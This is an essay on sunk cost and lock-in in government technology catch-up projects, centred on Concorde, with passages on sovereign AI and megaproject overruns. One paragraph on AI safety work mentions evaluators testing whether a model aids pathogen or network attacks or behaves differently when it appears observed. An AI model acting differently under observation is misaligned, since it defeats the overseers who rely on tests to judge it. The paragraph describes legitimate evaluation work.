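# Sunk cost and lock-in in state-backed technology catch-up projects

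## What a catch-up project is and what counts as abandoning one

A catch-up project is a state-backed effort to match a technology in which foreign firms or states already lead. Governments have run them in airliners, computers and computer chips, and several now run them in artificial intelligence. Such a project has to reach the frontier, the best performance anyone has achieved at a given time. Much of the money often goes to a national champion, a firm that the government favours as the country's competitor in the industry. These projects take years and cost a great deal, and some keep receiving money long after their funders have stopped believing in them.

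Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France agreed to build in 1962, is the famous case. In June 1964, a British civil servant advised in a memo that the rational course "would probably be to drop the Concord" (*Briefing notes for the Prime Minister*, The National Archives, 1964). Spending would reach no more than £50 million by the end of that year, and Britain could have written off its half. But the civil servant thought the aircraft had become such a symbol of modernisation that dropping it was politically impractical. *Why economists don't fly Concorde* (Arnold, 2003) quotes an internal British government paper from 1971 whose author called the aircraft "a commercial disaster" that "should never have been started", yet thought London had to commit itself to it "whole-heartedly and publicly". Concorde entered airline service in 1976.

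Officials got the bad news early and wrote it down, but the project went ahead. Explaining why requires being clear about what kind of project it was and what "went ahead" means.

### A moving target and a foreign price

Apollo, the American moon programme of 1961 to 1972, is a poor model for a catch-up project, although people often cite it as the model for a national technology effort. The Soviet Union was ahead in parts of spaceflight when Apollo began, but nobody had landed on the moon, so the Americans were attempting something new rather than matching what another country had done. The goal was also fixed, so a programme that ran two years late would still have reached it, with some loss of national pride. Nobody could have bought a cheaper landing from abroad in the meantime.

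A catch-up project has to match a leader that keeps improving. Suppose the best foreign computer doubles in performance every two years, and a government starts a six-year project to equal the machine it sees today. If the project finishes on time, its computer will have one eighth of the performance of the best then on sale. If it finishes three years late, its computer will have less than one twentieth. Planners therefore have to aim at a forecast of where the leader will be, and the forecast can be wrong even when the engineering succeeds. Concorde's designers set out to make it no noisier than the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8, the big jets of the day, and they managed it. But by then manufacturers had brought out quieter engines and regulators had tightened the noise rules, according to *Concorde* (Owen, 2002), the record of a seminar of people who had worked on the aircraft.

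The leader also has a large influence on the price, because an airline that dislikes the price of a British jet can buy from Boeing instead. W. D. Lowe, a Concorde captain and manager at British Airways, told the seminar that what an airline will pay for an aircraft has nothing to do with what the aircraft cost to develop. Ordinary infrastructure such as bridges and power lines also runs over budget, but owners of big public works often hold a monopoly, as *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* points out, and can recover the extra cost through higher charges or taxes.

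Concorde counts as a catch-up project because its backers wanted to match America's position in the airliner market, even though the aircraft was supposed to be faster than anything the Americans had in service. Sir Philip Jones, who directed the project for the British government from 1971 to 1973, recalled the early reasoning at the seminar: America dominates this market, we want to be in it, so "let's take the next leap ahead". Leapfrogging is a risky way to catch up because the leader's customers may not want the new product. The world's airlines were by then turning to jumbo jets.

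### Why governments start them

Ministers rarely have a single reason for backing a catch-up project. When the British cabinet considered Concorde in November 1962, R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, reported that it might "enhance British and French prestige". He also warned that staying out "could well mean contracting out of the large passenger aircraft business". The cabinet had an estimate of at least 150 sales, most of which would have had to be exports. Jobs came to matter more as the workforce grew. In 1969 the minister responsible, Tony Benn, reminded colleagues that 16,000 people were building the aircraft. Security mattered little for Concorde, but it is a major reason for backing computers and chips, because armed forces depend on both and a foreign supplier can stop selling them.

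Suppliers had motives too, and governments sometimes had to create the supplier first. Aubrey Jones, Britain's minister of supply in the late 1950s, had officials tell the country's aircraft firms to reorganize or expect no further orders. The resulting mergers produced the British Aircraft Corporation, which built Britain's share of Concorde.

Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, sorts the attractions of very large projects into four "sublimes": engineers' delight in pushing technology, politicians' delight in visible monuments, the pleasure businesses and unions take in money and jobs, and the appeal of something large and beautiful. Concorde had all four. Persistence depends on when each kind of benefit arrives. Jobs and a good deal of the prestige come as soon as work begins, while exports come only if the project gets close enough to the frontier for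 foreigners to buy the result. A project can therefore be failing at its stated purpose while still delivering most of what its supporters get out of it. Protection against being cut off falls between these cases, since a domestic product that lags the frontier a little still has some value as insurance.

### The same ambition in AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that performs at or near the best level anyone has reached. Developers make one by running huge amounts of text, code and images through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts the material well. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A model can lose its frontier status when somebody else releases a better one, which tends to take months in AI but took a decade in airliners.

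States that want such a model, or at least dependable access to one, usually speak of sovereign AI, meaning models, computing power or services that a state controls or can count on without foreign permission. The London think tank Chatham House reviewed national strategies and found most of the old motives: national security, economic growth, better public services, and bargaining room between the United States and China. Some governments also want models that handle their own languages and reflect their own values. States now worry about foreign access to their data as well as about being cut off. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel American companies to hand over data that they store abroad, and in November 2025 a Canadian government white paper warned that such foreign claims put the country's control of its data at risk.

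Many sovereign AI projects are not catch-up projects. Switzerland built Apertus, a fully open public model, so that people could audit it and use it in many languages, and it could serve those purposes from well behind the frontier. Chatham House judges that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, and that an entirely homegrown capability is unrealistic for Britain. But a country can try to match the leaders without hoping to dominate them. South Korea, which announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025, wants no critical part of its AI systems to depend on a foreign company or government. The closer a government comes to promising AI as good as the best, the more the history of airliners and chips applies to its project.

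AI safety work is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and governments fund a growing amount of it. Evaluators test whether a model will help somebody make a pathogen or break into a network, and whether it behaves differently when it appears to be under observation. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model pursue the aims people intended and to detect when it is pursuing something else. Oversight bodies range from regulators that can demand information from developers to technical institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which examines companies' models for the government. Much of this work requires computing power and researchers whom AI developers would also like to hire, so a government that funds both a national model and a safety institute may find the two competing for the same staff and computing power.

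### Ways of quitting

How often do governments give up on such projects? That depends to a startling degree on what one counts as giving up.

The number of projects a government has abandoned can depend entirely on the definition of abandonment. Five aircraft projects that the British government was backing in the mid-1960s are an example. In 1965 it cancelled three military ones, the P1154 fighter, the HS681 transport and the TSR2 bomber. In 1969 it left the Airbus project, the subject of *Perfidious Albion?*, and the other partners carried on. In July 1974 the British prime minister and the French president agreed to finish the sixteen Concordes already in hand and build no more. Britain abandoned three of the five projects if only cancellations count, four if withdrawals count too, and all five if completion at a much smaller scale also counts. The military aircraft were not obviously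 catch-up projects. Without them, the same definitions give a count of none, one or both of the remaining two. The five projects were picked for convenience, so they are weak evidence about governments in general.

A government can also abandon a project less visibly. It can sell the national champion, perhaps to a foreign buyer, in which case the factory may stay open but the country no longer has its own contender. It can let a programme's funding expire before the goal is reached, with nobody asking for a renewal. Or it can keep the budget and the building but change the purpose. For example, a programme to build a world-class national AI model might be renamed and its staff reassigned to help local firms use foreign models. A change of purpose is the hardest exit to count, because it may have no date or announcement and everyone involved has a reason to describe it as progress.

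A government abandons a catch-up project when it gives up the original goal, whether by cancellation, sale, expiry, completion at a much smaller scale, or renaming under a new goal. Defining abandonment by the goal rather than the budget covers all of these cases. A programme that reaches its goal has not been abandoned, even if it then closes on schedule or loses money. The definition can be hard to apply, because ministers often state goals vaguely and "much smaller" is a judgement call. Sixteen aircraft against a forecast of 150 is clearly much smaller, but a chip plant at two thirds of its planned size would be harder to judge.

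The British and French governments never cancelled Concorde, but they did abandon the project they had approved, which was expected to win a large share of the world market. They did so twelve years into the project, eighteen months after Pan American had dropped its options on the aircraft and the export market had collapsed.

### What large projects usually cost

Overspending alone is weak evidence that a project has failed, because nearly all large projects overspend. Flyvbjerg defines a megaproject as a complex venture that typically costs a billion dollars or more and takes many years to build, and reports that nine in ten go over budget. Rail projects overrun by 44.7 per cent on average and then attract about half the expected demand. Roads overrun by 20.4 per cent. Large information-technology projects have worse extreme cases, which make up one in six projects and overrun by 200 per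 cent on average. Flyvbjerg sees no improvement over seventy years of data, and partly blames early commitment to one concept, which leaves alternatives unexamined and leads to larger commitments later.

The rail and road averages need care when applied to an airliner or an AI model, because they come from a sample of 258 transport projects, 167 of them roads and 181 of them in Europe. Overruns in other samples in *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* range from about 8 per cent for 620 Norwegian road projects to 117 per cent for 180 nuclear reactors. The closest comparison there to a catch-up project is a sample of 22 American military aircraft and missile programmes from 1945 to 1958. Their costs overran by 79 per cent after correction for inflation, and their schedules by half. Andrew Marshall and William Meckling, who studied those programmes at the RAND Corporation, an American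 research institute, concluded in 1962 that the overrun grows with the size of the technical advance, and many later studies have agreed. The sample is small and old, but it is a better starting point than roads for estimating a catch-up project's overrun.

Cost overruns are also hard to compare because researchers treat inflation differently and many never state which estimate they are comparing the final cost with. The choice of estimate can affect the result more than anything else. *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), a British government history, compares a final cost of over £1.3 billion with an original estimate of £70 million, a more than eighteenfold increase. The final cost is about eight times the £150–170 million estimate that the cabinet saw in 1962. Neither comparison adjusts for 1970s inflation.

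Abandonment also distorts the record of cost overruns. Builders seldom leave a bridge half finished, so a table of completed bridges includes nearly every bridge started. Software and research projects often stop when they miss their targets, so their average overrun depends on whether the researcher includes the abandoned ones. A widely quoted 1995 survey by the Standish Group, an American consultancy, included them and reported an average overrun of 189 per cent for projects that had stopped or overspent, while other studies of software put the average between 33 and 50 per cent. Myddelton's *They Meant Well* (2007) covers only "government project disasters", which can show how projects go wrong but not how often. If two governments begin with the same estimates, the one that stops its bad projects early and leaves them out of the figures will look better at estimating costs than the one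 that finishes them all.

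## Sunk cost: when past spending should count and when it should not

A project that has badly overspent may still be worth finishing. The government cannot recover the money already spent, which economists call a sunk cost, whether it continues or stops. It can only compare the future benefits of finishing with the remaining costs.

### The stopping rule

That comparison gives a rule for when to stop: continue only if the expected value of finishing exceeds the remaining cost plus the salvage value that carrying on would forfeit. In symbols, continue if

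V > C + S

V is the value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of an airliner worth 20 counts as 10. C is the cost from today to completion. S is what stopping now would recover, such as equipment that can be sold and engineers other projects can use. Stopping can also bring bills, which reduce S. Drummond's (2015) public lecture on failing projects, *Knee deep in the big muddy*, mentions penalty charges to contractors, redundancy payments and the cost of ripping out half-finished works. If such bills push S below zero, a government may be right to finish something worth less than its remaining cost.

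The rule does not include past spending. For a catch-up project, V is the term that most needs revisiting, because a foreign rival can suddenly cut the value of the finished product by announcing a better one, even if the engineering is going to plan.

Suppose a government approves a project that engineers expect to cost £8 billion and that would be worth £10 billion when finished. After the government has spent £6 billion, the engineers say they need another £6 billion, though only £2 billion is left in the budget. Ignoring salvage value, the government should continue, because spending £6 billion more will buy something worth £10 billion. The project will now lose £2 billion overall, but stopping would lose the whole £6 billion already spent.

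The engineers spend another 6 and again say they need 6 more. Continuing looks right again for the same reason, although the total will now be 18. The same thing could happen at 18 and at 24. A project that is always 6 away from completion passes every review, so ministers can follow the rule each time and still spend a ruinous amount.

The estimate is at fault because it doesn't account for the engineers' earlier underestimate. They previously estimated 6, but the true cost was at least 12, counting the 6 they then spent and the 6 they are now asking for. If the new estimate is too low by the same factor, the project needs 12 more. That exceeds 10, so the government should stop. Past spending matters here only as evidence about the remaining cost.

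The same correction at the first review would not have changed the decision. The original estimate of 8 had grown by half, to 12, so a sceptical minister would have raised the new estimate of 6 to 9, which is still under 10. If the government could have salvaged 2, the bar would have been 11 and the sceptic would have stopped. The record of similar projects is usually a better guide than a single past error. Early American military aircraft and missiles overran by 79 per cent on average. Had the government applied that average to its first estimate of 8, it would have expected a cost of more than 14 and would never have started.

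### What people do in experiments

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. The first review shows that this is not always a mistake. Psychologists became interested in it because people seemed to do it even when it was plainly a mistake.

In Barry Staw's founding experiment, from 1976, business students played the finance chief of a struggling company and chose one of two product lines to receive $10 million. They then learned how both lines had done over the next five years. Half heard that their choice had kept losing money while the other line recovered, and half heard the reverse. They could then divide another $20 million between the two lines as they liked. Other students got the same story, except that somebody else had made the first choice. Staw found that people gave far more to a failing line if they had picked it themselves.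 The company had sunk the same $10 million either way, so Staw had isolated the wish to justify one's own decision from the pull of the money already spent.

The finding has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment in Polish with 365 people, one and a half times as many as he had. Participants put more money into whichever line was doing better, and whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. However, the replication did not ask the responsible participants to write a short justification of their choice, as Staw had, and writing it may be part of what commits people. FORRT's entry on Staw's paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, records a 2022 replication attempt as mixed. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three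 Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

The best-known experiments on sunk cost itself are in Arkes and Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one, the first 60 people to ask for a season ticket at a university theatre were randomly charged the normal $15, $2 less or $7 less. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. Everyone had the same right to attend, so the price they had paid should not have mattered. The design is clever, but the evidence is weak. The difference had vanished by the last five plays, and the bigger discount had no more effect than the smaller one. Even the first-half difference reaches the usual level of significance only on the more lenient one-tailed test, which Arkes and Blumer used. The essayist Gwern, in *Are Sunk Costs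 Fallacies?*, quotes a complaint by the economist Daniel Friedman and colleagues that Arkes and Blumer neither explain why they split the season in half nor report significance for the whole season.

Another of their experiments resembles a catch-up project. Students imagined running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the work was 90 per cent complete, another firm began selling one that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should still spend the last 10 per cent. A second group was told that the company had spent nothing so far and could use its last $1 million to start such a plane against the same rival. Only 10 of 60 said it should.

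The gap is huge, but it may not all be bias. The first group was paying $1 million for the last tenth of a $10 million aircraft, while the second was paying $1 million for a whole aircraft, presumably a worse one. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and reran the second version with a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But those students had to spend the full $10 million, and someone who thinks the plane would sell for $3 million should finish it for $1 million but refuse to build it for $10 million. Neither comparison keeps both the plane and the remaining cost the same.

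In a follow-up, Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the chance that the plane would succeed financially. The average estimate was 41 per cent among those who had already invested and 34 per cent among those who had not. This matters more for governments than the headline result because it means past spending can bias V. An official can apply the stopping rule correctly and still make the wrong decision if having spent the money makes the prospects look better.

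People can become trapped by the time they have spent as well as the money. Drummond describes an experiment by Jeffrey Rubin and Joel Brockner in which people tried to solve a crossword for an $8 prize that shrank as the minutes passed. They could leave early with $2.40 or queue for a dictionary, which did not exist. Most (87 per cent) stayed beyond the point at which waiting began to cost them money, and they waited longer if the prize shrank slowly or if they had no chart of what the delay was costing. In a follow-up experiment, people who had to actively decide to stay were less likely to get trapped than people who stayed by default.

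*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 62 experimental results on whether to continue a project and found a moderate effect of 0.44 standard deviations. This means the average person who has already spent money on a project is more willing to continue than about two thirds of people who have not. It would take about 75 unpublished studies with null results to reduce this to a small effect. The effect was larger when there was a long delay between the first decision and the next, which is a bad sign for projects that last a decade. Training in economics did not clearly reduce the effect.

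The results vary widely, though, and much of the evidence comes from students answering questions about imaginary money. The effect often shrinks or disappears when real choices are at stake. In a computer treasure hunt run by Friedman's team, people paid to sail to each island and then paid to dig, and most ignored what the voyage had cost. In Zambia, households that paid more for a water purifier were no more likely to use it. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), whom Białek and colleagues cite, found the usual bias when they asked people hypothetical questions and the opposite when the same people made actual choices.

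Some of the positive results may also reflect a desire to finish things. Several experimenters have separated how much somebody has spent from how close the project is to completion, and found that closeness explains most of the effect. The radar plane was 90 per cent complete, so that result may partly reflect the same desire. The experiments therefore support a real tendency to keep going, of uncertain size, but are less clear about whether sunk money causes it.

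### Good reasons to persist

Some persistence that looks like a fallacy is sensible. The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2007), whom Gwern quotes at length, observe that past spending usually carries information. It can indicate what statisticians call the hazard, which here is the chance that the next unit of spending will complete a still-unfinished project. If a builder is working through a known list of tasks, the hazard rises as the list gets shorter, so a large sunk cost is a sign that completion has become more likely. If a team keeps failing at a problem that may have no solution, the hazard falls, and a large sunk cost suggests that more spending is less likely to finish the project. Past spending should have no influence on the decision only if the hazard stays exactly constant.

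The project that is always 6 away could, in principle, be that constant case. If each unit of spending has a one in six chance of finishing the job, the average remaining cost is 6 at every review. A project that has reached a total of 18 has then been unlucky, but the engineers were honest every time and continuing is still right. But such a project would exceed its estimate only about a third of the time, whereas Flyvbjerg reports that nine in ten megaprojects go over budget. Bad luck cannot account for most of those overruns, so the sceptical minister should go on doubling.

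Option value is a better argument for persisting. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later, and it is valuable if new information will arrive before the choice has to be made. At the second review, the corrected remaining cost was 12 and the project was worth 10. That 10 could be the average of two equally likely outcomes, one in which foreign airlines want the aircraft and it is worth 20, and one in which they don't and it is worth nothing. Finishing the aircraft without knowing whether they want it would lose 2 on average. But if the government could find out by spending 1 on a prototype to show the airlines, then half the time it would go on to pay 12 for something worth 20 and gain 8, and half the time it would stop. The average gain would be 4 before subtracting the 1 spent on the prototype, so the government should build the prototype but not yet commit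 to the aircraft.

The wider the range of possible results, the more the option is worth. If the aircraft were worth either 14 or 6, the prototype would only just pay for itself. McAfee and colleagues point out that a large loss can therefore be a reason to carry on, because it shows that results vary more than anybody thought. This argument is easy to abuse. It justifies only paying for the test, and only if some test result would make the government stop.

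A government can also wait to see how the market develops. Keeping a small team together in the meantime preserves the option to finish the project, since a government that disbands its team may have to rebuild it from nothing. In a catch-up project, however, the frontier moves during the wait, so this option loses value every month.

The value of learning is also a legitimate part of V if somebody estimates it and checks whether the same engineers could learn as much on a cheaper project. Designers may learn enough from a first aircraft that loses money to avoid losses on the second. The economist Felix Hoeffler has argued that people who finish what they start learn the value of their choices faster than people who keep switching. Too often, though, people cite learning only after the sales forecast has collapsed.

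Past spending can also be a reason to continue when people have forgotten why they began a project. Baliga and Ely (2011) argue that the decision to begin is itself some evidence that the project was a good idea. A new minister with few records might therefore reasonably defer to whoever approved it. This defence is hard to apply to Concorde, because its officials kept thorough files that recorded many doubts.

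McAfee and colleagues also argue that someone with few years left has less chance to recover the cost of starting afresh, and so may be right to continue with what is under way. This applies far more to a minister two years from an election than to the country, which has longer to recover that cost.

Finally, a government may persist to protect its reputation. Partners and suppliers will ask for better terms from a state that has abandoned them before. But if a state is known for never quitting, firms can expect rescue and so have little reason to control their costs, a problem known as the soft budget constraint.

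It can be hard to tell at the time whether a project is failing. Priandi, Fernandez and Sandeep (2020), in *'Escalation of Commitment' as a Force for Good?*, follow an accounting system that an Indonesian government agency began in 2010 as a one-year project. The system failed its acceptance test at the end of 2011, but a World Bank grant kept it going and it passed in 2014. By 2018 it had replaced the old system throughout the agency, which then began extending it to the rest of the government. The researchers take this as evidence that feedback on a struggling project is ambiguous and that persisting can be reasonable. They are probably right about the ambiguity. But a single success, in a study whose first author worked for the agency, does not show how often such persistence succeeds, or that this system was worth seven extra years of effort.

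Giving up too early is also a mistake, though it attracts less ridicule. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, who ran experiments with innovation managers, treat it as a separate error with its own effects on the next project. Drummond warns that budgets can cause it. In experiments, people cut their investment as they neared a budget limit. When work is on schedule, a spent budget does not by itself show whether the remaining work is worth doing. But if the budget is gone and the work is only half finished, the government has important evidence that its estimates were wrong.

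### Does the bias explain governments?

Psychologists and biologists also call the sunk cost effect the "Concorde fallacy", a name that assumes the aircraft is an example of it. Gwern accepts that big organisations probably have trouble with sunk costs, but doubts that psychology is the cause. Gwern argues that the politicians and officials who keep a project going do not bear the nation's loss themselves, and may find at each stage that continuing serves them best.

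The stopping rule can express this argument exactly. At the second review, the country would have to spend another 12 on something worth 10, so it should stop. But taxpayers, not the minister, pay the 12 over several years, and any salvage goes to the treasury. If the project stops, the minister faces a day of bad headlines and a delegation from the factory. A minister in that position can apply the rule without any bias and still decide to continue.

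If bias keeps a project going, the people in charge should think better of it than outsiders do, as the students who had already paid for the radar plane did. If interests keep it going, they could know perfectly well that it is a bad project and continue anyway. The British papers on Concorde fit the second explanation, because officials had recorded their doubts from early on. The London Stock Exchange's TAURUS, a computer system that collapsed after three years and almost £500 million, looks more like a mixture of the two. A member of the group monitoring it told Drummond that the project team "couldn't believe that it wouldn't work". Later the technical staff realised that it would never work as planned, and by then they just wanted to get it done.

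If managers continue projects to justify their own past decisions, as Staw argued, cancellations should rise when new leaders take over, since they have no past decision to defend. Gwern mentions an unpublished 2001 study by Barron and colleagues, which found that companies were significantly more likely to cancel projects after the top managers left. But new managers may also cancel projects to clear out their predecessors' favourites, and Gwern finds it unclear whether such power politics explains the result.

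Gwern goes further and suggests that an occasional Concorde may be unavoidable if a government is to commit itself to anything, because one that policed every project for sunk costs might end up paralysed. This may be true, but the evidence offered for it is slight. The closest test comes from a bank that tried to stop its loan officers from putting more money into bad loans. Some of them found ways round the new rules, but the bank still seems to have benefited overall.

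Bias and interest are also less separate than this argument suggests, because politicians answer to people who have the bias. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated decision-makers who put in more money after an earlier investment as more competent, warmer and more confident than those who stopped. With no earlier investment, the ratings reversed. A minister who privately wants to cancel a project may therefore be right to expect voters to think less of anyone who does. When Congress reviewed the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981, Senator Jeremiah Denton said that ending the project after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer, who quote the speech, accept that the project's supporters may have had other motives, but are interested in why senators chose this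 argument to use in public, presumably because they expected it to work.

People who understand this can use it to get projects built. Arkes and Blumer also quote an American nuclear executive who explained that the trick was to start building new plants before the industry's opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody would stop the work. Arkes and Blumer call that reasoning irrational, but the executive may have had a point. Spending the money early lowers the remaining cost, so it can be right to finish a plant that should never have been started. In the worked example, no sensible government would have approved a project worth 10 if it had known the cost would be 12, but once it had spent 6, finishing for another 6 was the right decision. Anyone who wants such a project built therefore has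 good reason to estimate the cost at 8 at the start.

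## Treaties, coalitions and jobs: why Concorde was not cancelled

Concorde became hard to cancel early in its development. By June 1966 Britain had spent about £40 million on the aircraft, and officials expected its share of the development costs to reach £250 million. Yet Sir Burke Trend, the Cabinet Secretary, advised the prime minister, Harold Wilson, that the project had reached, or perhaps already passed, the point of no return. Trend's brief, which Owen reprints, deals mainly with the consequences of withdrawing. Past spending cannot explain his judgement, because most of the money was still unspent.

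Lock-in occurs when earlier choices have made changing course costly, whether or not staying is worthwhile. Unlike a sunk cost, the cost of leaving lies in the future, so a sensible government should count it. A locked-in government may also know that it is losing money. In the stopping rule, exit costs reduce the salvage value S and can push it far below zero.

Economists often use "lock-in" in a narrower sense. In the 1980s Paul David and W. Brian Arthur described markets in which each new user of a technology makes it more attractive to the next. The usual example, which *Actors and Processes* repeats, is the QWERTY keyboard, because the more people type on it, the harder it is to switch to another layout, even a better one. Arthur showed formally how small historical events could tip a market towards an inferior technology. Concorde never had a growing number of users. A treaty, diplomatic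 hopes and a workforce kept the project going, and its backers had arranged part of this deliberately. Two governments can renegotiate a treaty between them, which gives them more control over their lock-in than a single typist has over the standard keyboard.

### A treaty without an exit

The agreement that Britain and France signed on 29 November 1962 has seven short articles. The two governments promised to share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally, and to make every effort to carry the programme out. They set no cost ceiling, review date or procedure for leaving. The commitment had grown during the drafting. In July the draft covered only further feasibility studies, for which the Treasury had set a limit of £50,000. By early November the plan was to design an aircraft, and the signed agreement also covered producing it.

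No Cabinet minute explains the missing exit clause, but several people close to the negotiations gave reasons at the seminar Owen edited. Christopher Benjamin, a private secretary in the aviation ministry, had once asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating. Thorneycroft replied that you could not begin something so big with the French by assuming you would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard from colleagues that the omission was deliberate, because the French usually backed out. Aubrey Jones, the minister of supply who first suggested a joint aircraft to the French, was tired of the British Treasury cancelling aircraft and thought it would find a joint project harder to stop.

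These are memories from more than thirty years later, but they all suggest that the backers wanted it to be hard to leave. That can be reasonable, because a partner that is free to leave may do so halfway through and take what it has learned. But the treaty bound Britain as tightly as France, for an aircraft that the Treasury already expected to go over budget and lose money.

It also changed the stopping rule, V > C + S. Denza found that, by precedent, Britain would have to compensate the French for the losses its withdrawal caused. If France finished the aircraft alone, Britain would still pay half the bill and get none of the credit. This makes S roughly equal to −C, because leaving costs Britain as much as its share of the remaining work. The two terms cancel and the rule becomes V > 0, so Britain should finish any aircraft worth more than nothing, whatever it costs.

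That result holds only if France would have carried on alone and won in court. If the French also wanted to stop, they would have had much less to claim for. Much therefore depended on what the French really wanted, which British ministers found very hard to ask.

### Labour tries to leave, 1964–65

Labour took office in October 1964 with a large balance-of-payments deficit. Ten days later it published a statement that promised to cut "prestige projects" and said it wished to re-examine Concorde. According to *A treaty too far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002), ministers did not discover that the agreement was a treaty rather than a commercial contract until they considered the consequences.

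Roy Jenkins, the new minister of aviation, was not in the Cabinet, and his colleagues had not consulted him about the decision. He heard about it on his third day in the job and then had to go to Paris to explain it. The French stayed calm and left open the possibility of suing at the International Court in The Hague, without quite threatening to do so. The government's law officers advised that Britain would lose such a case and might have to pay about £200 million.

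Jenkins told the seminar that the politics of the £200 million worried him as much as the sum. Whenever the government refused to pay for something, its opponents would say the money would have been there if ministers had not thrown away £200 million on breaking the law. The damages, he thought, "would assume much more reality than the money we were saving". The government was also about to scrap three military aircraft, and Jenkins warned the Cabinet that the British Aircraft Corporation could not survive losing both Concorde and the TSR2 bomber. In January 1965 ministers decided to continue with Concorde. They cancelled the TSR2 that April, which made Concorde more expensive because the two aircraft had been sharing the development of an engine.

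Jenkins later heard from senior people that the French had been about to give in, but he could never verify it. He came to believe that a confidential approach could have led to "a quiet funeral" for Concorde. Sir Richard Way, his top official, had already called the announcement a textbook example of how not to do it. But Handel Davies, an engineer who spoke to French officials at the time, had no doubt that they would have gone to court, although he could not say what French ministers would have done.

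If Jenkins was right, both governments might have been glad to stop, but each had good reason to wait for the other to go first. The first to leave would pay damages and take the blame, and the other could then cut its own losses when it chose. Trend suspected as much in 1966, when he wondered whether the French would mind calling a halt "if they could throw all the blame on the British Government".

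### Buying an exit, 1966–68

In the same brief, Trend calculated that a levy on sales might recover £30–35 million of Britain's £250 million, assuming 150 aircraft were sold. He wrote that the economic case for withdrawing was "stronger than ever", but that withdrawing could cost nearly as much as staying. A year later, when the estimate for the whole programme had passed £550 million, he was much more sceptical of the reasons for staying. He questioned whether the French would sue, and whether leaving would make them any more hostile to British membership of the European Economic Community (EEC), since staying had not made them any friendlier. He took the damage to the aircraft industry more seriously. He suggested asking independent experts to review the project, so that both governments would have a respectable excuse for dropping it.

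In January 1968 the Cabinet had clear enough figures to compare the costs and savings of cancelling Concorde. Cancelling would save about £200 million, but Britain would owe its own firms about £50 million in cancellation charges, and the court might award France as much as £200 million. Britain would therefore lose about £50 million by cancelling if it had to pay France in full, and save about £150 million if it paid France nothing. On money alone, Britain should have cancelled unless the chance of having to pay France in full was above three in four.

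Ministers could also wait until 1969, when poor orders might give them legal grounds to leave. Waiting would use up £100 million of the saving, and the £50 million in charges would still be due, leaving a gain of £50 million. Cancelling immediately was better if the chance of paying damages was below one in two.

The Attorney-General told the Cabinet that Britain had no legal grounds for leaving the project and advised against it. But M. J. Michell, who joined the British ministry's Concorde division in 1969, gathered from conversations many years later that the French ministry's lawyers had expected a claim against Britain to fail. This account is second-hand, and Michell does not date the lawyers' advice. If he is right and they already held this view in 1968, Britain stayed in partly for fear of a lawsuit that the French lawyers expected to lose.

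Some ministers wanted to cancel anyway, since the damages would not fall due for about three years. Others objected that this would be "tantamount to raising a forced loan from the French". The Cabinet decided to wait and asked Tony Benn, the minister of technology, to agree with the French on conditions for continuing, preferably a minimum number of firm orders. Later that year, six years after the treaty was signed, Benn and his French counterpart, Jean Chamant, agreed on something like an exit clause. Its terms in effect defined when circumstances had changed enough to end the project.

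Benjamin thought the constant reviews might themselves have done harm. Ministers reconsidered the project every three to six months, and he wondered whether Concorde might have reached the airlines before they committed to the Boeing 747 if the government had simply pressed on. The delay may have lost a few sales, but it is very unlikely to have lost 150, given that in 1966 officials expected Concorde to cost 25 to 35 per cent more to operate than ordinary jets.

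### The advice that ministers kept back

The best opportunity to cancel Concorde probably came in the summer of 1970. The Labour minister Barbara Castle recorded in her diary that most ministers had agreed they could not cancel before the election but should aim to do so straight afterwards. Labour lost the election to Edward Heath's Conservatives, who had promised to stop supporting failing industries and could have blamed the whole thing on their predecessors.

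*When Missions Fail*, an archival study by the historian Tom Kelsey (2023), shows that officials at the Ministry of Technology gave their new minister, Geoffrey Rippon, a paper with two options. He could cancel Concorde immediately or continue until after the 1971 test flights at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. Most of their evidence favoured cancelling. "Concorde is not an economic project," they wrote. Stopping would save about £150 million, or roughly £2 billion in 2023 prices. It might also help the balance of payments, because workers would move to industries that exported more. On prestige, they warned that national morale would suffer if no foreign airline bought the aircraft.

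Officials also warned that putting off the decision until after the Mach 2 test flights would in practice commit Britain for good, because so much money and work would go into the project in the meantime.

Other departments had reached similar views. Officials at the Board of Trade, which was responsible for the nationalised airlines, told their minister, Michael Noble, to argue for cancellation. They said the airlines would need subsidies to fly Concorde, and that other firms had quickly taken on skilled workers after earlier projects such as the TSR2 were cancelled. Foreign Office officials thought that leaving the project would have little effect on the talks about joining the EEC. The engineers running the project disagreed. R. R. Duddy, one of its directors, argued that cancellation would destroy Filton, near Bristol, as a design and assembly works and leave it a mere subcontractor to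 the Americans.

Very little of this reached the Cabinet. Rippon admitted in his memorandum that the economic prospects were not encouraging, but he thought it "too early" to decide. He stressed export earnings and the need to keep the French friendly, and left out his officials' doubts about both. In his own memorandum, Noble avoided the question of whether to continue. Kelsey concludes that by this stage officials were not duping ministers and that, if anything, "ministers hoodwinked the Cabinet".

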